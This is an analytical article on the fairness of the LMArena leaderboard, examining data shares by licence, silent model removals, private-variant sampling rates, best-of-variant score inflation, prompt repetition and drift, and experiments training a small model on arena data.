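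Battles with unreleased models are a more serious gap, because some providers test many more of them than others. Singh and colleagues found that the Arena appears to remove these battles from the data it publishes. LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release tests by spring 2025, compared with just over 400 public models, across text, images and other tasks. At 1,000 votes each, 300 tests would add up to 300,000 battles, a tenth of the 3 million votes. (Some of those votes may be in the counts after all, if the Arena kept them when a model was released.)

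Leaving out these battles understates how much data every provider with private tests received. It also makes the published shares too low for the companies that test most heavily and too high for those that test little or not at all. For example, if the missing private appearances equal a tenth of the public ones, a company with 20% of the public appearances would really have 22.7% of the total if it had half of the private ones, and 18.2% if it had none.

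### Share per model

A licence class can have a large share because it contains many models or because each model appears often. Subtracting the 83 open-weight and 41 open-source models from 243 leaves 119 proprietary ones, which gives these averages:

| Licence class | Models | Data share | Share per model | Appearances per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% | about 31,000 |
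| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% | about 21,500 |
| Open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% | about 13,000 |

Proprietary models had 2.07 times as much data as open-weight models. There were 1.43 times as many of them, and they averaged 1.44 times as much data per model, so the two factors contributed about equally. Proprietary models had nearly seven times as much data as open-source models, and about half of that gap also comes from the number of models. But if open-weight and open-source models are grouped together, the number of models explains none of the gap, because there were 124 open models and 119 proprietary ones. If every model had received an equal share, proprietary models would have had 49% of the data.

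These averages do not show that the Arena favoured proprietary models because of their licence. Models collect more votes the longer they stay on the Arena, and the Arena has said that it shows the best models more often. Singh and colleagues found that providers with higher top scores tended to have more public models and more battles, and acknowledge that capability is an important factor. A fair test would compare open and proprietary models with similar scores and release dates.

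Some models may also be in the wrong licence class. Singh and colleagues counted a model as proprietary if the leaderboard gave its licence as "Other" or only as a dash. They counted models under DeepSeek's own licence as open-weight but DeepSeek's MIT-licensed models as open-source.

### The dispute over 8.8% and 40.9%

LMArena disputed the study's claim that open-source models made up 8.8% of the leaderboard. It said that open models made up 40.9% in its official statistics of 27 April 2025, and that the study's calculation left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma.

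The study and LMArena used different definitions of open models. The study gives 8.9% for models with permissive licences and a separate 29.7% for open-weight models. Together these make 38.6%, which is 2.3 points below LMArena's 40.9%. A few days' difference in the data or a different treatment of unclear licences could explain the remaining gap. LMArena was right that 8.8% would badly understate the share held by all models with published weights, but the study did count Llama and Gemma, in its separate open-weight category.

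*Celebrating Community Impact* gives the figure as "nearly 41% of battles involving an open model", but LMArena probably meant 41% of appearances, the unit the study uses. If open models make up 38.6% of appearances and the Arena pairs models independently, about 62% of battles involve at least one open model. That share could be as low as 41% only if open models almost always met other open models.

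The average proprietary model had about 1.7 times as much data as the average open model on the study's figures, and still about 1.5 times as much using LMArena's figure.

### Removals

The Arena can stop a provider's supply of prompts by removing its models from battles. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models averaged ten battles or fewer, presumably per day, between 3 March and 23 April 2025. The Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. They call the others "silently deprecated", meaning the Arena cut their sampling rate to almost nothing without notice.

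However, the study sometimes applies that label to all 205 models, though its own breakdown implies a lower number. About 30% of proprietary models and 2.4% of open-weight models were both inactive and on the official list. That is roughly 38 models, which leaves about 167 that the Arena removed without listing them. The study also states that 64% of the silently removed models were open-weight or open-source. That share fits 107 of the 167, whereas open models make up only 53% of all 205. It is unclear why the other nine listed models are missing from the breakdown.

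The study gives removal rates of 80% for proprietary models, 87.8% for open-weight models and 89% for open-source models. The last two are probably swapped, since 36 of 41 open-source models is 87.8% and no whole number out of 41 gives 89%. With the two rates switched, the totals add up if there are 120 proprietary and 82 open-weight models, rather than the 119 and 83 in the table above. The switch doesn't affect the argument.

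The removal rates look similar, but proprietary models were almost twice as likely as open ones to be still receiving new prompts. About 24 of 120 proprietary models (20%) were still active, compared with 14 of 123 open models (11%). With so few models still active, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time even if licence made no difference. The difference in notice of removal is much clearer, as the Arena had listed 36 of the 96 inactive proprietary models as retired, but only two of the 109 inactive open ones.

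The Arena has practical reasons for removing models. It gets a limited number of votes each day, and keeping old models leaves fewer votes for new ones. It also has to remove some models because their provider has closed the API. Under the policy that Singh and colleagues examined, the Arena could retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer members "and/or" if more than three providers offered models that scored higher and cost no more. Singh and colleagues object that "and/or" leaves it unclear whether one condition is enough, and that the policy does not define a series. Price is also a doubtful test for an open model, because hosts can charge different amounts for it.

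Removing a model from the Arena affects its provider less if the provider has a successor ready. When Google releases a new Gemini and the Arena retires an old one, Google keeps receiving prompts, but a university group with only one model stops receiving them if that model is removed. In spring 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and DeepSeek each had between three and ten active public models. Together they had at least 25 of the 38 that remained.

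LMArena promised in its response to mark retired models explicitly. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) now directs readers to a list of removals on GitHub. Comparing that list with recent vote counts would show whether it is complete.

### Vote totals in late 2026

In Arena's table from mid-November 2026, the 315 highest-ranked entries have 11.2 million appearances. Proprietary models make up 177 of these entries and 67% of the appearances. The proprietary share of appearances across the whole leaderboard is probably lower, because the remaining 110 or so entries are mostly older open models. Arena has said that more than half of the models on its text leaderboard have an open or other non-proprietary licence.

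Across these 315 entries, proprietary models have on average 1.6 times as many votes as open ones. Among the hundred highest-scoring entries the ratio is only 1.2, as the 78 proprietary entries average 46,900 votes and the 22 open ones average 39,200. This supports the Arena's explanation that it favours strong models whoever makes them, although models in the top hundred also tend to be newer.

Concentration among companies has hardly changed. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have 63% of the votes in the top hundred; Anthropic has about 26% and Meta under 3%. The four companies have 58 of the hundred entries, so most of their share comes from having many models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 counts twice because it has separate entries for two settings. Together they have 173,552 votes, more than four times as many as the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Ai2's five highest-ranked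 models have 29,428 votes in total, fewer than Kimi K3 alone.

Lifetime vote totals reflect both old and new sampling decisions. The two largest totals among the 315 belong to models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus with 194,909 votes and Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B with 156,876. Comparing the November table with the October one that IT之家 reproduced, with entries matched by maker, price and score, can show which models have received votes recently. IT之家 (2026) printed the same vote counts a week later, so the Arena had apparently not updated the table in between.

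| Model | Maker and licence | October | November | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | Google, proprietary | 31,437 | 62,675 | +31,238 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google, proprietary | 4,892 | 20,779 | +15,887 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | Meta, proprietary | 14,694 | 26,806 | +12,112 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba, proprietary | 25,378 | 36,936 | +11,558 |
| GLM-5.3 (Max) | Z.ai, MIT | 20,049 | 31,604 | +11,555 |
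| Kimi K3 (Max) | Moonshot, own licence | 30,351 | 41,402 | +11,051 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic, proprietary | 6,272 | 15,793 | +9,521 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic, proprietary | 79,415 | 84,375 | +4,960 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, MIT | 4,069 | 4,064 | −5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic, proprietary | 65,192 | 64,260 | −932 |

Licence does not predict vote gains well in this small group. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, both with published weights, gained about as many votes as the proprietary models from Meta and Alibaba, and more than any of the Anthropic models in the table. These four gains, all between 11,000 and 12,200, are roughly what one would expect from the Arena's 2026 policy, under which public models typically have an equal chance of selection. But Gemini 3.8 Flash gained nearly three times as many votes as Kimi K3, and MiMo-V2.6-Pro gained none. MiMo-V2.6-Pro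 had few votes and a wide margin of error, which would have brought it more battles under the Arena's earlier rules. The Arena may have withdrawn it from battles, or its host may have stopped serving it.

The negative changes show that the Arena sometimes deletes votes it has already counted, so a total is not a complete record of a model's battles. The totals also don't show which days a model appeared on, or who hosted it and therefore received the prompts.

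The totals also leave many appearances unexplained. The 9.2 million votes that Arena reported on 22 November imply about 18.5 million appearances, but the top 315 entries account for only 11.2 million. The 112 entries below them would need to average about 65,000 votes each to supply the rest, nearly twice the average of the top 315. Some of the missing appearances may therefore belong to models not on the leaderboard, including unreleased ones.

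## Sampling rates and private variants seen in scraped battles

Vote totals do not show which models the Arena was using each day, and they leave out most tests of unreleased models. To observe both, Singh and colleagues wrote a script that used the Arena as a visitor would. It recorded 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. At about 150 battles a day, that is only 39 days of data, so the script probably missed more than half of the period.

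In each battle the script first asked "Who are you?" or a slightly longer version. It then asked something that both models would get right, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. After the vote the Arena revealed the models' names, and the script saved them with the answers. Since the Arena discards votes that are no longer blind, the scrape should not have changed any scores.

Released models appeared under their public names. Unreleased ones had code names such as "kronus" or "raspberry", and Singh and colleagues assigned each to a provider based on its answer to the first question. Kronus, for example, answered 73 times that it was Llama, trained by Meta.

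The method is less reliable for other models. Only three of Raspberry's answers named Amazon, and most of the rest named no maker. LMArena's own experimental systems gave OpenAI or Google as their maker. Nvidia's two variants described themselves as built on Meta's Llama, so another company's version of Llama could be mistaken for one of Meta's if its answers were shorter. Fourteen code names remain unassigned.

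### Each provider's highest daily rate

For each model, Singh and colleagues found its highest daily share of scraped battles, using only days with at least 100 battles. A provider's maximum sampling rate is the highest such share among its models. The table gives a selection of these rates, with the 95% interval for a sample of that size.

| Provider | Model | Status | Battles | Rate | Interval |
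|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma | private | 52 of 152 | 34.2% | 27–42% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | public | 34 of 100 | 34.0% | 25–44% |
| xAI | anonymous-test | private | 22 of 100 | 22.0% | 15–31% |
| Meta | gaia | private | 27 of 151 | 17.9% | 13–25% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | public | 29 of 179 | 16.2% | 12–22% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | public | 24 of 182 | 13.2% | 9–19% |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | public | 23 of 182 | 12.6% | 9–18% |
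| Cohere | grapefruit-polar-bear | private | 18 of 165 | 10.9% | 7–17% |
| Ai2 | Tülu 3 8B | public | 6 of 175 | 3.4% | 2–7% |
| Reka | margherita-plain | private | 5 of 151 | 3.3% | 1–8% |

A model's highest daily sampling rate overstates its usual rate, because random variation raises the measured rate on some days. If the Arena puts a model into exactly 8% of battles every day, the highest rate over 30 daily samples of 150 battles will typically be about 13%. A provider with ten such models has 300 daily rates, and the highest will typically be about 15%. Google had 25 models in the scrape and Reka had one, so Google's maximum would tend to be higher even if the Arena treated both providers the same.

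Luck of this kind cannot explain the difference between 8% and 34%, however. The intervals for Google and OpenAI lie far above those for Ai2 and Reka, so the Arena used some models much more than others on those days. But those days were unusual. OpenAI's peak came on 28 February, the day after it released GPT-4.5, when many visitors would have wanted to try the model and its score was still uncertain. Google's peak, on 31 January, was for a model that the public could not identify.

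The maximum can also understate how many prompts a provider received, because it counts only one model. On 31 January another private Google model, goblin, took part in 36 of the same 152 battles. If the Arena already required a public model in every battle, enigma and goblin were never in the same one, and Google received prompts from 88 battles, or 58%, through the two models. Including two public Google models that also peaked on 31 January, the company had at least 35% of all appearances that day, compared with 19.2% of public appearances over the longer period.

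Ai2's 3%, at the other end of the table, is not far below an equal share. Each battle has two models, so the rates of all models add up to 200%. If a dozen private variants had run alongside the 38 public models still active that spring, equal sampling would have given each of the 50 models 4%. The Arena seems to have sampled Ai2's models about as often as a typical model, and others several times as often.

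### Models compared on the same day

Comparing models on the same day avoids mixing a launch week in February with a quiet day in January. The scrape recorded 151 battles on 19 March. Meta's gaia took part in 27 and Ai2's OLMo 2 32B in five, a ratio of 5.4 to one. With so few battles, the true ratio could be anything from about two to about 14. If the Arena had sampled the two models equally often, a gap this wide would occur in only about one in 9,000 samples. The comparison is somewhat selective because gaia was Meta's most frequently used variant, but even after allowing for dozens of possible pairs, the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

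Two more Meta variants, falcon and rhea, appeared 16 and 15 times that day. Meta therefore received prompts from up to 58 of the 151 battles through three unreleased models. Ai2 received prompts from at most five battles through its newest public model, and fewer if another firm hosted it.

Singh and colleagues believe such rates are often inconsistent with the Arena's stated policy and with the sampling rule its team proposed in 2024. The ratio of 5.4 is weaker evidence of a departure from the 2024 rule than it seems, because that rule reduces a pair's weight steeply as votes come in. If OLMo's pairs had about three times as many votes as gaia's, the rule would produce a ratio of about five. Gaia may well have been newer, since 27 of its roughly 43 recorded appearances fell on that day. But OLMo was also new, since its name carries the date March 2025, and it did not exceed 3.3% on any well-sampled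 day. Unless its first days fell into a gap in the scrape, it never had the early burst of battles that the 2024 rule would give any new model.

Other models with published weights did get such a burst. On 20 January DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 each took part in about 13% of battles, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B reached 10.7% on 11 March. Some models from big companies had low peak rates. Claude 3 Opus, by then a year old, never exceeded 1.7%, and IBM's two Granite models stayed below 6%. Neither the licence nor the size of the company predicts these rates well.

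Whether a model was unreleased seems to have mattered more than which company made it. Amazon's three public Nova models peaked at between 4% and 5%, but two of its private raspberry variants reached 13% and 16%. Cohere's public Aya Expanse models peaked at about 4%, and its four private text variants at between 7% and 11%. These comparisons are within a single company, though they use each model's best day. On 16 March, Nvidia's two private models appeared in 19 and 18 of 143 battles, close to the 21 of Meta's kronus. So the Arena does not seem to have reserved high rates for Meta's and Google's variants.

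LMArena's stated preference for the best models could explain the sampling rates of leading public models, but not why Cohere's private variants appeared so much more often than its public models, since Cohere was not near the top of the leaderboard. A preference for new models, which was also part of the 2024 rule, explains this better. Singh and colleagues give the same reason, and point out that a growing number of private variants leaves fewer battles for public models.

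### Unreleased models as a source of prompts

Singh and colleagues found 27 private models from Meta, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and four from Cohere in the ordinary text battles they scraped. In a smaller scrape of about 500 vision leaderboard battles in March, they found 16 more from Meta. They found none from academic laboratories. Their NeurIPS abstract still gives the figure of 27 but no longer names Meta. It adds that the provider then released one model, which reached second place.

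The number of variants is a poor measure of how much data they brought in. Adding up the answers in which each private text model identified its maker gives a better one:

| Provider | Private text variants | Identifying answers | Per variant | Share of scraped battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10 | 985 | 99 | 16.8% |
| Meta | 27 | 623 | 23 | 10.6% |
| Amazon | 7 | 272 | 39 | 4.6% |
| Cohere | 4 | 265 | 66 | 4.5% |
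| xAI | 1 | 73 | 73 | 1.2% |
| Nvidia | 2 | 58 | 29 | 1.0% |
| OpenAI | 2 | 53 | 27 | 0.9% |

Google's ten variants appeared in battles more than one and a half times as often as Meta's 27. Seven of Meta's, named unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7, were identified only 18 times in total, so they either ran very briefly or started near the end of the scrape. But Meta ran most of its tests within a few weeks, and its share was much higher on some days. On 12 March, three of its variants appeared in 59 of 152 battles.

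Adding Alibaba, Reka and StepFun, which had one private variant each, brings the total to about 2,390 answers, or about a fifth of all model appearances in the scraped battles. A few of these answers may come from the vision scrape, and the count excludes the 14 unassigned models. If no battle had two private models, about 40% of battles included one. The published data shares omit these battles, so they miss a large part of the data Google and Meta received in early 2025. The Llama 4 launch made this an unusual quarter, and the proportion of private models may have been lower at other times.

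Cohere's own tests show more directly how many prompts another variant brings in. With one private variant, it collected 5.9% of the Arena's prompts, and with three it collected 19.4%, so each variant added about as many prompts as the one before. The scrape supports a total of that size. On 11 March, the best day for all three variants, they appeared in 41 of 150 battles, or 27%. This growth cannot continue indefinitely, because at 6.5% each, a dozen variants would nearly fill the 80% of battles that the later policy leaves open to unreleased models.

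Cohere is also much smaller than Google or Meta, so its experience shows that a company of moderate size could get a large share of the prompts by running more variants, but only if it knew this was allowed. Singh and colleagues believe the Arena told only certain providers, partly because they found no private tests by academic labs. LMArena denied any preferential treatment and pointed to its public policy of March 2024.

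LMArena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers may test several variants, and the 2026 policy does. The promise suggests that the 2024 policy did not say so clearly, and a university group could have read it without realising that it was allowed to submit ten models at once. Academic groups may also have had other reasons for staying away, such as the cost of hosting several models during a test.

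LMArena cited its nine tests for Cohere, more than it ran for xAI or OpenAI, as evidence of equal access. The scrapes found only six private variants from Cohere, three from OpenAI and one from xAI. Part of the difference may come from tests run after March, but the scrapes probably also missed some models, which supports the paper's claim that its counts are too low. The Cohere example is also weaker evidence than LMArena suggests, because the company had never tested a private variant before 2025 and submitted its first ones to measure the advantage of private testing.

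It is less certain how long other companies had been testing several variants at once. Singh and colleagues argue that the practice is older than their scrape, because Google took first place on 14 November 2024, lost it to OpenAI on 20 November and regained it with another model the next day. Google was probably testing more than one model at a time if it came first twice in a week, but it could have submitted successive versions a few days apart.

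In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena defended both the tests and the use of the data, calling it "a positive thing" if they help models match the preferences of millions of people. This is a reasonable defence of using the data, but it does not address the objection that some providers get far more of it than others.

### Publishing only the best variant

A provider that tests several variants can also decide which score the public sees. It may withdraw an unreleased model during a test, but under Arena's 2026 policy nobody can stop the test of a public model once it has begun. This advantage is separate from access to data, because the provider would still have the prompts if Arena published every score.

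*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats the number of copies of each model as its producer's choice. In this theory, votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so copies of the same model have the same true strength and their scores differ only by chance. In practice, providers submit variants that differ from one another, and the two sides disagree about how to count those differences.

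Singh and colleagues simulated variants with true scores scattered around 1,200 and found that the best of ten would stand about 100 points above the average, though their appendix gives a gain of only 50 points for twenty. A gain of 100 from ten variants requires a standard deviation of about 65 points among them, and LMArena objected that they had chosen this spread arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note by LMArena, describes a simulation of identical variants that started from real Arena data and showed a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. For the same case, the study's formula gives 17.7 points, or about 14 using the exact average for the highest of 50 results instead of an approximation. The two sides therefore nearly agree on how much luck adds, but Singh and colleagues also count real differences between variants as score inflation, while LMArena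 regards them as help in finding the better model. Such differences can be large: two versions of Cohere's Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them, although some of those 38 points may also be luck.

LMArena has the better argument about what the published score means. If one variant really is 38 points stronger and the provider releases it, the higher score is correct for that model. In a post quoted by The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, LMArena wrote that finding the variant users like best "doesn't mean the leaderboard is biased". But a provider that can try 27 variants on real users is more likely to find a strong one than a provider that tries one.

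The defence also depends on the provider releasing the variant it tested. A provider that lists a model on the Arena before its public launch must now confirm in writing that the listed and released models are identical, and the Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if they differ.

If a model's score is 11 points too high by luck after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes reduce the expected excess to about 5.5 points, even if the Arena still counts the old votes. In 2025, LMArena planned to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only for providers that had tested more than ten models in parallel. Under the 2026 policy, the Arena marks the score of every anonymously tested model as preliminary until the model has "enough" votes from after its release, a number the Arena does not specify.

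## How well past arena prompts predict future ones

A provider can use the prompts it collects in December to prepare a model for battles in January, but this helps only if January's visitors ask for similar things. On a fixed test, a developer can train on the questions themselves. LMSYS (2024) presented the Arena as a remedy for this, because it tests models on a continuous stream of new prompts from real people.

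Some prompts repeat earlier ones, and a model that has trained on a good answer can give it again. More often, the prompt is new but of a familiar kind, such as a question about a Python error or a request for a cover letter. Training on similar past prompts still helps with these, so counts of duplicates understate how useful old prompts can be.

### Repeats in Cohere's records

The Arena had removed duplicates from the datasets it published, so Singh and colleagues turned to the requests that Cohere's own servers had received. They analysed 197,217 conversations with a single user message, from November 2024 to April 2025. About 62% had gone to Aya models and the rest to Command models. Removing duplicates cost them 20.14% of the prompts in an average month and 26.5% in March 2025. (They left February out of the monthly figures because it had too little data.)

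The overlap between months says more about the future. Of December's prompts, 7.3% turned up again in January in exactly the same words. The figure rises to 9% with near-duplicates, which Singh and colleagues found by turning each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

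The cosine similarity of two prompts' embeddings equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and is lower for prompts with less in common. Singh and colleagues required a similarity above 0.95 to count a prompt as a near match, which probably allows a changed word or two but not a thorough rewording. Since including near matches added only 1.7 points, most of the repeats they found were exact copies. This suggests that the repeats were more likely to be greetings and well-known test questions than requests from different people who happened to need the same help.

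These figures come from Cohere's traffic alone, so they miss many repeats. Suppose Cohere's models take part in 10% of battles and Cohere receives a visitor's question in December. If another visitor asks the same question in January, Cohere has only a 10% chance of receiving it. The overlap across the whole Arena must therefore be higher than 7.3%, and a provider with more traffic would find more matches in its own records.

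The figures for repeats within a month, by contrast, are inflated because Cohere receives the same prompt twice when two of its models meet in a battle. If Cohere's models filled 10% of the places in battles and the Arena drew them independently, about 5% of the requests Cohere received would be these second copies. Cohere was testing three private variants in March 2025, which may have contributed to that month's peak. The overlap between December and January is not affected, because both copies of a prompt from one battle arrive at the same time.

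Even a modest number of repeated prompts could matter at the top of the leaderboard. If 7.3% of a model's prompts were repeats, and preparation raised its win rate on them from 50% to 70%, its overall win rate would rise to about 51.5%, a gain of 10 Arena points. The real gain is probably smaller, because the leading models already answer prompts such as greetings well, which leaves little room for improvement.

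### The Arena's own count

In April 2025 LMArena published its own count, *How Many User Prompts are New?*, in which Dunlap, Lu and colleagues examined 355,575 battles from May to December 2024. They treated two prompts as duplicates if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, a threshold they chose by reading examples. Roughly 75% of each day's prompts had no duplicate on any earlier day, and this share settled between 70% and 80% as earlier prompts accumulated.

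Variations on "hi" in different languages made up 2.1% of the data. Other repeated prompts were questions that users know trip up language models, such as how many r's are in "strawberry" or whether 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. Users ask these when a new model is released. New prompts were unusually scarce in the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o.

Many visitors also send the same prompt several times in a row to see how other models answer it. When Dunlap and colleagues included matches from the same day, they gave 65% in one place as the share of prompts already seen and in another as the share that was unique. The second reading fits their other figures. If 35 prompts in 100 were repeats, and 60% of those came from the same user on the same day, removing them would leave 79 prompts. Of these, 65 would be unique, or 82%, close to the 80% they report. Same-day repeats are of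 little use to a developer, who cannot train a new model within the day.

The two teams' results are less similar than they look. Singh and colleagues' 20% covers copies within a month, including those from the same day, while Dunlap and colleagues' 25% covers looser matches with any earlier day. The teams also used different embedding models, so their similarity thresholds of 0.7 and 0.95 can't be compared directly.

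A third count comes from the text battles that the Arena released in July 2025. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) started with 60,810 English conversations from that release. Filters for exact duplicates, common templates and overlap with other collections removed 6% of them.

| Source | Prompts | What counts as a repeat | Compared with | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
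| Singh and colleagues | Cohere's requests, Nov 2024–Apr 2025 | duplicates | same month | 20.14% on average |
| Singh and colleagues | Cohere's requests, Dec 2024 | exact copies | January 2025 | 7.3% |
| Singh and colleagues | Cohere's requests, Dec 2024 | similarity above 0.95 | January 2025 | 9% |
| Dunlap and colleagues | Arena battles, May–Dec 2024 | similarity of 0.7 or more | all earlier days | about 25% |
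| *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* | English conversations, Apr–Jul 2025 | exact copies and common templates | same dataset and other collections | 6% |

The 6% is probably too low for live traffic, because the Arena may have removed many duplicates before the release. But there is no sign that Arena users are unusually repetitive. The same filters removed 7% of ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users shared. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that repeated templates made up 39% of WildChat-4.8M, another public collection of chatbot conversations.

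The Arena also limits how much the most common prompts can affect the ranking. On 14 July 2025 it strengthened a filter that caps the number of votes kept for each prompt in the most frequent 0.5%. The filter drops about 10% of all votes, according to Arena's changelog. It works by hashing, which turns each text into a short code, so it probably misses some reworded questions. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, found 205 slightly different wordings of the strawberry question in the July dataset, though these made up only 0.15% of its 135,634 votes.

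About three quarters of prompts were new by the Arena's fairly loose standard, and many of the rest were greetings or stock test questions, so memorising old answers is unlikely to help a model much. However, less than 1% of Arena prompts matched questions in popular benchmarks, so practising on those benchmarks is a poor substitute for knowing what Arena users ask.

### Changes in language and topic

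The value of old prompts also depends on how fast the mix of prompts changes. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Their public data end in August 2024, and the later figures rely on battles involving Cohere's models. There are about 3,400 of these battles a month on average, enough to estimate the January share to within about two percentage points. Cohere's Aya is a multilingual model, but this should not distort the result much because users don't know which models are answering.

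The overall trend was steady enough to predict, but individual languages were not. Chinese prompts rose from between 5% and 7% in 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when the Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. *mR3* (2025), which used the July 2025 dataset to train models that judge answers, gives its composition as 52% English, 10% Polish, 7% Russian and 5% Chinese. Russian had stood at 15.7% in December 2024. A developer who matched its training data to that month's languages would have had more than twice as much Russian as it needed by the following summer. (The two figures come from different samples, so the true fall may be smaller or larger.)

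These shifts can change which model wins. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) lists pairs of models in the same dataset whose order depends on the prompt's language.

Topics have changed too, though the figures are harder to interpret because LMArena also changed the language model that sorts prompts into categories. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reported more coding and "hard" prompts after 17 April 2025, and fewer prompts about mathematics, creative writing or following precise instructions. In LMArena's tests, the old classifier labelled about 57% too many prompts as instruction following, and the new one labelled about 21% too few. The switch alone would have roughly halved that category and raised the share of hard prompts by about a fifth. It does not explain the fall in creative writing, since both classifiers put almost the same number of prompts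 in that category.

The Arena can also change the data by redesigning its site. A new interface, officially launched on 27 May 2025, lets users continue a conversation after voting. The Arena then draws two new models and gives both the winning answer as context. About 30% of votes in the new data came from these later rounds. All the Gemini models did worse in them, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. A provider with only older data had no examples of users asking its model to continue from a rival's answer.

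Drift makes recent prompts more useful than old ones, because they are closer to what the next model will be asked. A company that received the most prompts in 2024 therefore loses some of its advantage unless it keeps receiving the most. Developers who rely on public releases can fall far behind. In September 2026, *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) still described the July 2025 dataset as the latest, though the newest prompts in it were about 14 months old. Arena says the platform had meanwhile grown to more than 700 million conversations. Its new users may well ask for different things.

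### Benefits that do not need repeated prompts

A developer can benefit from Arena data even if no visitor repeats a question. The simplest use is to adjust the mix of training data. If a quarter of Arena prompts concern code and a tenth are in Polish, a developer can train its model on more of both, using material from other sources. This requires little data. For a topic that makes up 10% of prompts, a random sample of about 3,500 is enough to estimate its share to within one percentage point. Cohere received that many single-message prompts in about three days. For this purpose, a much smaller provider with a recent sample could learn nearly as much as OpenAI could from its million or so battle appearances.

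More data helps when a developer writes synthetic prompts. The developer can give a language model a few real questions, ask for hundreds of similar ones, and train on good answers to them. Singh and colleagues point out that a small set of real prompts may be enough to produce synthetic data close to the original. That is plausible for common subjects, but rare ones need more real prompts. Jung and colleagues sorted the July dataset into 400 narrow topics, an average of about 340 prompts each. A language with 0.1% of the prompts would have only about 136, spread across all subjects. A provider with ten times as many prompts could cover such cases much better.

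A developer can learn which answers users like by training a reward model on votes, as the Arena did for AutoEval, and can then use the model to score answers to prompts from any source. The public votes are enough for a first version, since *mR3* used them for a similar purpose. Users' tastes may also change more slowly than the topics they ask about. LMArena estimates how much style, such as length and formatting, affects votes, and found these effects fairly stable over time. If they have remained stable, votes from 2025 could still help a laboratory that has no access to new ones.

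It is harder to say how much of the voting reflects taste that a developer could learn. The July dataset contains more than 1,000 prompts that are only a greeting. Jung and colleagues found that users picked a winner in 79% of these battles, compared with 72.5% in the whole dataset, even though the answers often barely differed. They suggest that the choices were arbitrary, but users may have preferred warmer or longer replies. If so, the same models should win these battles repeatedly. A developer that learned such a preference could apply it to every answer its model gives, including answers to new questions.

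## Experiments that train models on arena data

A provider that receives more prompts gains in rank only if it can turn them into better answers. Singh and colleagues tested this by training three versions of a small language model with different amounts of arena data. They compared the versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 hard prompts from the Arena. The version with the most arena data won 49.9% of its comparisons, and the version with none won 23.5%. They reported this as a relative gain of 112%, a figure that LMArena disputed.

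### Three mixes for one small model

The experiment started from the 7-billion-weight base model that Cohere uses for its Command family. A base model has learned to continue text but not to answer requests. Singh and colleagues trained it to answer them by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights to make the example answer to each prompt more likely.

The training examples came from Arena battles and a private Cohere collection that covered instruction following, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Arena examples made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training data for the three versions, which were otherwise trained identically. Each version was trained for 1,300 steps with 128 examples per step, or about 166,000 examples in total. This included about 50,000 Arena examples for the 30% version and 116,000 for the 70% version.

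Each version then answered ArenaHard's prompts, which are all in English. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model of about the same size. The three versions also took MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. In the table, the intervals and the gaps in Arena points are calculated from the win rates and the number of prompts.

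| Arena share | Arena examples | Win rate on ArenaHard | 95% interval | Gap to Llama in Arena points | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 23.5% | 20–27% | −205 | 66.5% |
| 30% | about 50,000 | 42.7% | 38–47% | −51 | 64.4% |
| 70% | about 116,000 | 49.9% | 46–54% | −1 | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues trained only these three versions and reported all of them, so they did not pick a flattering result out of many. They describe the gain as a lower bound because they did not search for the best data mix or training settings. But they did not tune the version without arena data either, and better settings might have narrowed the gap, which weakens their argument.

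### How 26 percentage points became 112%

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of 26.4 percentage points, or 112% in relative terms. For the 30% version, the gain was 19.2 points, or 82%.

A relative gain in win rate depends heavily on the choice of opponent. Converting the win rates to the Arena's scale largely removes this problem. If a model wins a share p of its comparisons with an opponent, the Arena's formula puts the gap between them at

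$$R_{\text{model}} - R_{\text{opponent}} = 400 \log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The version trained without arena data has a win rate of 23.5% against Llama, which puts it 205 rating points below. The version trained on 30% arena data is 51 points below Llama, and the 70% version is about level, so going from no arena data to 70% gains about 204 points.

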